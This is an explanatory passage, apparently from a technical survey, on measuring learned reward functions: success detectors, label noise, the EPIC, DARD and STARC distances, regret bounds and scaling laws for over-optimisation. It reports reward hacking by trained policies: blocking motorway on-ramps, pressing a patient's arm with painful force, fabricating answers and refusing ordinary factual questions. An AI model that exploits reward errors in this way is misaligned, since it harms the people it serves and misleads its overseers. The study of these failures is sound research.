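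Low recall can keep a policy from improving. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) tracked a reward model's errors during three training runs. In the run with low recall, the model rarely accepted a failure but missed so many successes that the policy's success rate stayed at about 50%. With high recall, the policy improved steadily over 200 steps. In a 500-step run, it improved and then collapsed as precision dropped sharply. Precision falls whenever successes become rarer, so the collapse may have caused part of that drop. The false-positive rate is also worth recording, since it does not depend on how often the policy succeeds.

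### An offline test of two success detectors

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also prioritised precision in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. They trained robot policies inside a world model, a network that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. Qwen3-VL, a general model that interprets images and text, classified each video as a success or a failure. They wanted high precision so that false positives would not misdirect training, and enough recall to give the policy something to learn from. They gave a reward only if at least four of five sampled verdicts were "success".

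To check the detector, they ran it on about 10,000 recorded attempts from each of four groups of simulated tasks, with success labels from the simulator. They compared it with Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data that included these tasks. The results for two of the groups, in per cent, were:

| Tasks | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (new objects) | Qwen3-VL | 90.6 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
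| Object (new objects) | Robometer | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Goal (new instructions) | Qwen3-VL | 61.1 | 24.5 | 35.0 |
| Goal (new instructions) | Robometer | 27.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |

Qwen3-VL also did well on the remaining groups, which tested new arrangements and long tasks, while Robometer did worse there than on Object. Wang and colleagues attribute the policies' small improvement on Goal to the poor detection there.

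The training results only partly agree with the table. Before training in the world model, the policy succeeded on 52.2% of Goal attempts. In a world model that had not been trained on these tasks, training with Qwen3-VL raised this to 56.8% and training with Robometer raised it to 61.8%, although Robometer had less than half of Qwen3-VL's precision. In a world model also trained on ten demonstrations, Qwen3-VL did better, reaching 58.2% compared with 53.2% for Robometer. Each figure comes from 500 test episodes, so chance may explain part of these five-point differences. The detectors' error rates may also have differed between the offline test, which used simulator recordings, and training, which used generated video.

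### Where the labels come from

A simulator can label thousands of attempts by checking where the objects ended up. On real robots, people usually have to label the attempts. *The Right Kind of Wrong* used partial-credit labels for 250 attempts, and in the spacecraft study one expert compared 148 pairs of clips. A stronger model can label far more examples than people can, but it also makes mistakes. According to the article *better reward models for robots*, the RoboReward team used GPT-5 mini to score shortened videos for training, but checked the 2,831 test examples by hand.

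Wrong labels put a ceiling on measured accuracy. If a share ε of the comparison labels is wrong at random, a reward with true ranking accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

With ε = 0.1, a perfect reward scores 90% and a reward that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The noise lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them. A reward can score above 90% only by making the same mistakes as the labeller, which is a real possibility if the same model labelled both the training and the test examples.

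Muslimani and colleagues point out that people find similar trajectories harder to tell apart, which lowers the accuracy ceiling. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers the direct arm to the fumbling arm only 71% of the time, so even the true reward would score 71% on a test of such pairs. It would score almost 100% on pairs that compare a direct arm with an idle one. Two accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if their test pairs are about equally hard.

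When successes are rare, a few wrong labels can distort the result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the labeller marks 1% of the failures as successes. About half of the labelled successes are then failures, so a perfect detector appears to have a recall of about 50%.

### Choosing examples that resemble the policy's behaviour

Any policy that starts from scratch needs a reward that is accurate on poor behaviour, as did the relearners in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a simulator's reward from camera images. They trained it on both expert and random behaviour, but it ordered the moments of random trajectories much less accurately than those of expert ones. The rewards in random trajectories stay low and differ little, which makes the moments hard to rank.

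Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect success using only expert demonstrations, ten for each group of tasks. They used early clips and clips from other tasks as examples of failure. A threshold of 0.9 worked on the demonstrations but rejected nearly every attempt by the policy, so they lowered it to 0.5. Training the policy with this classifier then reduced the average success rate from 43.4% to 31.7% in the world model that had not seen the tasks.

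A better test uses attempts by policies like the one that will be trained, including its likely failures. *The Right Kind of Wrong* tests its reward models on attempts by two robot policies that supplied none of the fine-tuning data. This shows whether the models can score unfamiliar behaviour correctly, but not how they will score a policy that has learned to exploit them. The 500 trajectories that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used have a similar gap, because they came from a policy being trained on the true reward, and that training gave it no incentive to exploit faults in the learned one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on several rewards, which gives a wider range of mistakes but requires some policy training.

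## Distances between whole reward functions

Ranking accuracy and TAC compare a learned reward with labels for complete attempts. If the true reward is available as a function, a tester can instead compare the two functions on individual steps. The comparison has to ignore rescaling and potential shaping, which made the raw difference misleading in the cup example. Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) for this purpose. It gives a distance between 0 and 1, and any two equivalent rewards are at distance 0.

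### Removing the shaping

EPIC first converts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping. Let S and S' be two states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and let A be a randomly drawn action. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

where E is the average over the random draws. The formula takes the original reward, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s', subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant.

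To see why shaping disappears, suppose someone adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, and let Φ̄ be the average potential. Each term then changes as follows.

| Term | Change caused by shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s', A, S')] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The changes add up to zero, whatever the potential.

The cup example has three states, so there are nine pairs of states to score. R pays 10 for moving the cup onto the shelf from the gripper or straight from the table, although the arm can't make that second move. Every other step pays 0. If all three states are equally likely, the canonical forms of R and its shaped version R' work out like this for the two useful steps:

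| Step and reward | Reward | γ × average from s' | −average from s | −γ × overall average | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table → gripper, R | 0 | 3.00 | −3.33 | −2.00 | −2.33 |
| table → gripper, R' | 5 | −2.22 | −3.53 | −1.58 | −2.33 |
| gripper → shelf, R | 10 | 0 | −3.33 | −2.00 | 4.67 |
| gripper → shelf, R' | 0 | 3.78 | 2.47 | −1.58 | 4.67 |

The other seven pairs match too.

### From canonical rewards to a distance

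EPIC then draws steps from the coverage distribution and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation does not depend on the scale of either reward, so this step removes the effect of positive rescaling. Two equivalent rewards have ρ = 1 and D = 0, uncorrelated rewards have D ≈ 0.71, and a reward and its negative have D = 1.

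With all nine steps equally likely, R' is at distance 0 from R, and the reward of −0.1 for shelving the cup is at distance 1. The raw difference had put them in the opposite order. The distance is undefined for the reward of zero everywhere, because correlation is undefined for a constant. Adding a bonus of 5 for each step from table to gripper gives a correlation of 0.88 and a distance of 0.25, yet the best policy under this reward picks the cup up and puts it back forever.

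### How much the regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If π̂ is an optimal policy for the learned reward, then

Regret(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution, and K measures how well that distribution covers what the optimal policies do. K must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any step is at least the probability that an optimal policy, for either reward, takes that step at any given moment. For example, if an optimal policy always starts with a certain step, and that step makes up one thousandth of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 1,000. If the step is missing from the coverage distribution, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

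EPIC's bound is loose. By the definition of K, a policy's expected reward at any moment is at most K‖R‖ in size, so its return lies within K‖R‖/(1 − γ) of zero. The regret between two policies therefore can't exceed 2K‖R‖/(1 − γ), however bad the learned reward is. EPIC's bound improves on this only if 16D is less than 2, which requires D below 0.125, or equivalently a correlation above about 0.97. An intermediate step of the proof gives a tighter bound, 4K‖C(R)‖D/(1 − γ), which by the same reasoning is informative below D = 0.5.

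In practice the requirement can be much stricter. For the cup, with even coverage of the nine steps, K is 9, ‖R‖ is 4.71 and 1 − γ is 0.1, so the bound is 6,788 × D. The arm can't lose more than 9, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.0013. Even the tighter version needs D below 0.009. The theorem is more useful for describing the limit. If coverage is adequate, the regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in environments with different dynamics.

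Skalse and colleagues add that some of EPIC's theorems fail if the canonical form and the correlation use different distributions. Tests on recorded behaviour usually use different ones, because they pair states independently for the canonical form but compute the correlation over steps that occurred. The case for EPIC in such tests therefore depends more on experiments than on the theorems.

### Experiments with EPIC

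Gleave and colleagues' simplest experiment used a 3 × 3 grid and two rewards named Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so training an agent would not distinguish them, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row and accepts a penalty of 1, because the direct route risks a fall with a penalty of 4.

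Five hand-written rewards were compared in PointMass, where an agent moves along a line towards the centre, for a total of 25 comparisons. EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001. Correlating the returns of whole episodes gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.56, because the episodes had different starting points. Different starting points can mislead TAC in the same way. A third method, which used gradient descent to search for the closest equivalent reward, gave an equivalent pair a distance of 0.58.

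A rough version of EPIC finished in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. The full version took just under two hours and made about a billion reward queries. The gradient-descent method took 31 hours according to the paper's text, but about 8 according to its table of running times. Training policies on the five rewards, with three seeds each, would have taken about four hours. The rough version of EPIC is therefore much faster than training policies, but the full version is only about twice as fast, at least in a task this easy to learn.

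The main test of prediction was PointMaze, in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data and trained policies on each with nine seeds. They then trained new policies on the same rewards in a second maze, where the wall was in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better in both mazes. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on steps taken by a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture that switched between the two.

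| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

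The two bottom rewards come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a reward network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a policy's while the policy learns to imitate the expert. The policies trained alongside these rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did very badly, as did the relearners in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. EPIC detected the problem with all three sets of steps, without any new training.

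These results show that EPIC can separate good rewards from useless ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose between two good ones. In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on the regression reward, even though the preference reward was further from the true one on all three sets of steps. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret repeatedly during reward learning and found that the two moved closely together.

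### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, called Mirage, to make their own method fail. It is identical to the true PointMaze reward except near one "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. A policy trained on it earns −30.4, about as low as with the worst adversarial reward.

| Test steps from | Distance of Mirage from the true reward |
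|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

On the expert's steps, Mirage scored the same as the true reward compared with itself, so a tester who used those steps would conclude that Mirage was practically perfect. The expert never goes near the mirage state, and the random policy seldom gets around the wall. The mixture often gets near the mirage state, because the expert's moves take it around the wall and the random moves take it away from the goal.

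Bad coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the test steps came from a random policy confined to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.71, higher than the 0.56 of one of the adversarial rewards. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a wide range of plausible steps. That would have been enough to reveal Mirage's fault, but its designers already knew where the fault was.

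### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form pairs every state with every other state, including pairs that no single action connects. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward isn't trained on such steps, so its scores for them are arbitrary.

In the cup example, suppose a learned reward is correct for every possible step but gives −10 instead of 10 for the impossible jump from table to shelf. This mistake can't affect any policy. The EPIC distance is still 0.47, even if EPIC computes the correlation over only the five possible steps, because the wrong score distorts the averages in the canonical form.

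Wulfe and colleagues' *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) changes those averages:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Now S' is a state that could follow s, and S'' is a state that could follow s', both supplied by a simulator or a learned model of the environment. Shaping still cancels. If all possible next states are equally likely, the distance in the cup example falls from 0.47 to 0.27. It doesn't reach 0 because the last term pairs S' with S'', and that pair can still be table and shelf. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs are not always real steps, but argue that they are much closer to real ones than EPIC's are.

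They compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to avoid moving balls, and Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. The distances below use steps from a random policy.

| Task | Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
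| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distances wrongly suggested that two usable rewards were almost unrelated to the true one. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but their distances differed by only 0.014, which is little indication that policies trained on one of them earn 60% less. Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the environment gave similar distances in most cases.

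DARD's advantage depends on the environment staying the same. EPIC deliberately includes impossible steps because a step that is impossible during testing may become possible after deployment. DARD also works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, the task where EPIC had done well.

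### Bounds on regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound should compare regret with the range of returns that policies can achieve. It instead uses ‖R‖, which rewards for impossible steps can inflate. If the true cup reward gave 1,000 for the jump from table to shelf, ‖R‖ would rise from 4.7 to 333, while the returns that the arm can achieve would still range from 0 to 9. They also show that EPIC can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD.

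Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for *Standardised Reward Comparison*. Each one puts both rewards into a canonical form, divides them by their size and measures the distance between the results. One canonical form, called VAL, is

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

S' is now the state that really follows action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Shaping a reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. Averaging over S' also removes the effect of redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes. Impossible steps have no effect, so the learned cup reward that scores the jump wrongly is at distance 0.

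Let d be the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards, and let the range be the difference between the best and worst true returns that any policy can achieve. Skalse and colleagues proved two results for a given environment:

- If training moves from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high, the loss of true reward is at most U × d × range.
- For some pair of policies like this, the loss is at least L × d × range.

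Because U and L are positive constants, a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In its original form, EPIC's bound covers only optimal policies, whereas this one also covers a policy that training has only partly optimised. The bounds on regret depend on the constants as well as the distance, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of 10%.

No distance can guarantee a lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a world that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies earn the same there, so regret is zero for any learned reward. STARC avoids the problem because it is defined for one environment, and in that random world it treats all rewards as equivalent. The tester therefore has to compute a new distance when the environment changes.

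Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with regret:

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, same norm as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sizes and differences measured by absolute values | 0.873 |

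The details of the calculation can matter more than the choice of method. Keeping EPIC's canonical form but measuring size and distance by the largest entries reduced the correlation to 0.052.

STARC distances are also hard to estimate in larger environments. In Reacher, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it (the real distance is 0), 1.26 for a reward with a second, smaller peak, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward (the real distance is 2). The estimates rank the rewards correctly, which is enough to choose between them, but they can't be used to certify that a reward is safe, because even a perfect reward can get an estimate of 0.90.

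### Evidence since 2025

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, studied what happens when the data contain only a small share of the possible steps. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If the rewards for the remaining steps are unknown, EPIC's averages are unreliable, and DARD's can be too. Nyanhongo et al. object to STARC because estimating V can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which a direct comparison is supposed to avoid.

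The SRRD distance adds further averages to the canonical form so that it tolerates uneven samples. In tests ranging from grids to StarCraft II, it was better at identifying when two inferred rewards came from the same agent. This is useful for sorting agents by their behaviour, which is a different task from predicting regret.

EPIC is still used where a true reward exists. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning image-and-text reward models brought them substantially closer to the true reward, measured by EPIC, in every environment tested. The paper presents this as evidence that the rewards themselves improved, since better policies alone could have resulted from lucky shaping effects.

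*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also uses EPIC. It compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises it. More rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because, according to the paper, later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms and seldom change the reward's structure. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this explanation.

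### The need for a true reward

All these distances need a second reward function to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards, but Gleave and colleagues say that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. The distances need a score for each step, so labels for whole attempts are not enough, and EPIC needs scores even for steps that nobody has observed.

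A benchmark's reward may not be the true one either, and a learned reward at distance 0 from it would share its faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 67 policies trained to walk or crawl with a simulated humanoid body. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a policy that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

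Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. The first is to fit a proxy reward to a large set of human data and measure how far other rewards are from it. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε. Finding ε still requires some true rewards, but only once for each benchmark. The second is to train reward models with different methods or data and see which ones cluster together. They reason that independent methods are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on the same mistake, but this reasoning fails if the models all learned from labellers who approved the same misleading camera view.

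## How a small measured error can produce a bad policy

A reward function can match the true reward on almost every test case and still train a useless policy, as the Mirage reward did. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of outputs, so a rare error barely lowers it. Training searches for the highest-scoring outputs, so outputs with wrongly inflated scores are among the first it finds.

### How searching finds rare errors

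Suppose 99% of a language model's answers to a question are good. The reward model ranks the good answers correctly among themselves, but it scores every bad answer above every good one. If a tester draws random pairs of answers, the reward model misranks only the pairs with one good and one bad answer. These make up about 2% of all pairs, so the ranking accuracy is about 98%.

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Here it picks a bad answer whenever the n answers include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

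| n | Chance of picking a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Reinforcement learning does worse than best-of-100 sampling. Best-of-100 doesn't change the model, so 37% of the time none of the 100 answers is bad. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so each round of training leads to more bad answers that the reward function rewards in the next round, until almost all of the policy's answers are bad.

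A test set can miss a rarer fault. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. Training draws far more answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 600 steps in each reinforcement-learning run, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 307,200 answers. A fault this rare would turn up about 31 times in such a run, even if the policy never changed.

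### What a small error guarantees

How small the measured error must be to rule out a bad policy depends on how often the test includes bad outputs. The simplest example has one question and two answers, a good one with a true reward of 9 and a bad one with a true reward of 0. The test draws the bad answer with probability q, which is at most 50%, and measures the learned reward's mean absolute error. An optimal policy for the learned reward gives the bad answer only if that answer scores at least as high as the good one. This requires the errors on the two answers to add up to at least 9, so the mean error must be at least 9q.

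Any mean error below 9q guarantees zero regret. But a reward with any nonzero mean error, however small, can produce the maximum regret of 9 if q is low enough. For example, a mean error of 4 is harmless when q is 50%. When q is 1%, a reward that gives 9 to the good answer and 10 to the bad one has a mean error of only 0.1, yet the policy trained on it always gives the bad answer.

Longer tasks work the same way. Let ε be the mean absolute error over the coverage distribution and δ the probability of the rarest step in it. The error on any single step is at most ε/δ, so the learned and true returns of any policy differ by at most ε/(δ(1 − γ)). The policy π̂ that is optimal for the learned reward has at least as high a learned return as the truly optimal policy, so

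Regret(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(δ(1 − γ))

Like EPIC's bound, this guarantee depends on coverage. δ can't exceed one divided by the number of possible steps, so the guarantee is useful for a small grid but not for a language model. A 20-word answer with 1,000 choices for each word has 10⁶⁰ possible versions, so ε would have to be smaller than anyone could measure.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) replaced this requirement with a weaker one. They measured the mean squared error ε² on outputs of the starting policy π₀, and how well π₀ covers the outputs of some good policy π\*. Their coverage number C is the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over outputs y drawn from π\*. If π\* always gives one answer that π₀ gives 1% of the time, C is 100.

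They proved that, whatever method someone uses to choose outputs with the learned reward, there are cases with a regret of at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the whole scale. For best-of-n they also proved an upper bound. On the same scale, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

Regret ≲ C/n + √(nε²)

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can produce any output up to n times as often as the starting policy, so the mean squared error among the selected outputs can be up to n times as large. If 1% of answers are bad and the reward overrates each of them by 1, ε² is 0.01. At n = 100, the second term is 1, which allows a complete loss.

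Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so making the error eight times smaller makes the regret four times smaller. Huang and colleagues also found in experiments on school mathematics problems that the accuracy of the selected answers first rose with n and then fell, while the answers' learned reward stayed high.

### Staying close to the starting policy

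Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y of the new policy π, measured in nats. In the example with 1% bad answers, a policy that gives only bad answers can be as close to the starting policy as log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

If the penalty is λ per nat, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(r̂(y)/λ), where r̂ is the learned reward. Suppose 1% of answers from π₀ are bad, and r̂ scores every bad answer one point higher than every good one. With λ = 1, the share of bad answers rises only to 2.7%, but it rises to 60% with λ = 0.2 and to 99.6% with λ = 0.1. The penalty λ = 1 is adequate for this error of one point but not for an error of ten, which would also raise the share to 99.6%.

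Very large errors in the reward can make a KL penalty of any strength ineffective. Suppose the starting policy produces a worthless output once in a billion attempts, and the reward gives that output 100,000 points. A policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the starting policy gains about 1,000 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting policy. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy more and more useful. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light tails.

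The *χ² divergence* is a stricter measure of distance. It is the average of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. The policy that is 0.15 nats away by KL divergence has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. Huang and colleagues proved that a suitable χ² penalty limits regret to about √(Cε²), the best that any method can guarantee, whereas there may be no strength at which a KL penalty achieves this.

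Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how accuracy and distance trade off. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

True gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

With r = 0.9 and a learned gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 10, the lower bound is −0.42, so the new policy may be worse than the starting policy. The theorem assumes that the new policy only does things the starting policy has some chance of doing.

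In this theorem, χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. Comparing only their choices within each state is not enough for long tasks. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy chooses similar actions, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on faulty rewards with different penalties. The traffic reward was average speed, and the policy increased it by blocking the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could move freely. The insulin reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment. For chat, they used a small reward model as the learned reward and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows median true rewards over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

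| Policy | Traffic | Insulin | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

The two ways of comparing policies are equivalent for single chat answers. The table uses the best strength for each penalty, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

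When distance is limited, the fair comparison is with the best policy within that limit. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) defines regret for language models this way. It builds on formal definitions for general decision problems, including those in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024).

### Measuring over-optimisation

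Ibarz and colleagues had already seen over-optimisation in video games. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

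The gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the loss from over-optimisation, and both depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

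The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy was calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes this formula as an upper bound. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did, both to achieve the same improvement and before over-optimisation set in. A safe distance for one method therefore can't serve as a limit for the other.

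Policies could be optimised further against larger reward models before the gold reward began to fall. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same at every reward model size while β fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold reward peaked later and at a higher value. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

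Random noise alone would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance. Selecting outputs whose learned reward is one point higher would still raise the true reward by 0.8 points on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helped.

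### What later studies found

The true reward also rises and then falls with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds this pattern in ordinary best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as one of four possible patterns. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

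When Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies with a KL penalty, the gold reward levelled off while the learned reward kept rising. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward had fallen at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to the penalty.

Accuracy averaged equally over all comparisons can hide serious faults in a reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies on two reward models, one built from Qwen and one from Llama, that were both 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. Policies trained on the Qwen-based reward invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Policies trained on the Llama-based reward did so for only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered,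 compared with 10% to 21% before training.

Other studies differ on how strong the penalty should be. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links weaker KL penalties to more reward hacking. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies and got the best gold ratings with the weakest penalty they tried. These results are compatible if all the policies in the second study were still on the rising part of the curve. The KL distances recorded in that study were below 0.9 nats, less than the distance of best-of-10.

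Raychev and colleagues confirmed that larger reward models train better policies, even when the reward model is already larger than the policy. They also found that policy size mattered with reward models that reason before giving a verdict. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, and one with 4 billion peaked around step 320. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared distances rather than training steps.

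Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data allows optimisation to go. They modelled answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

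Gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K term explains why the gain at first grows with the square root of the distance. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation only risks exploiting errors. More data raises this limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

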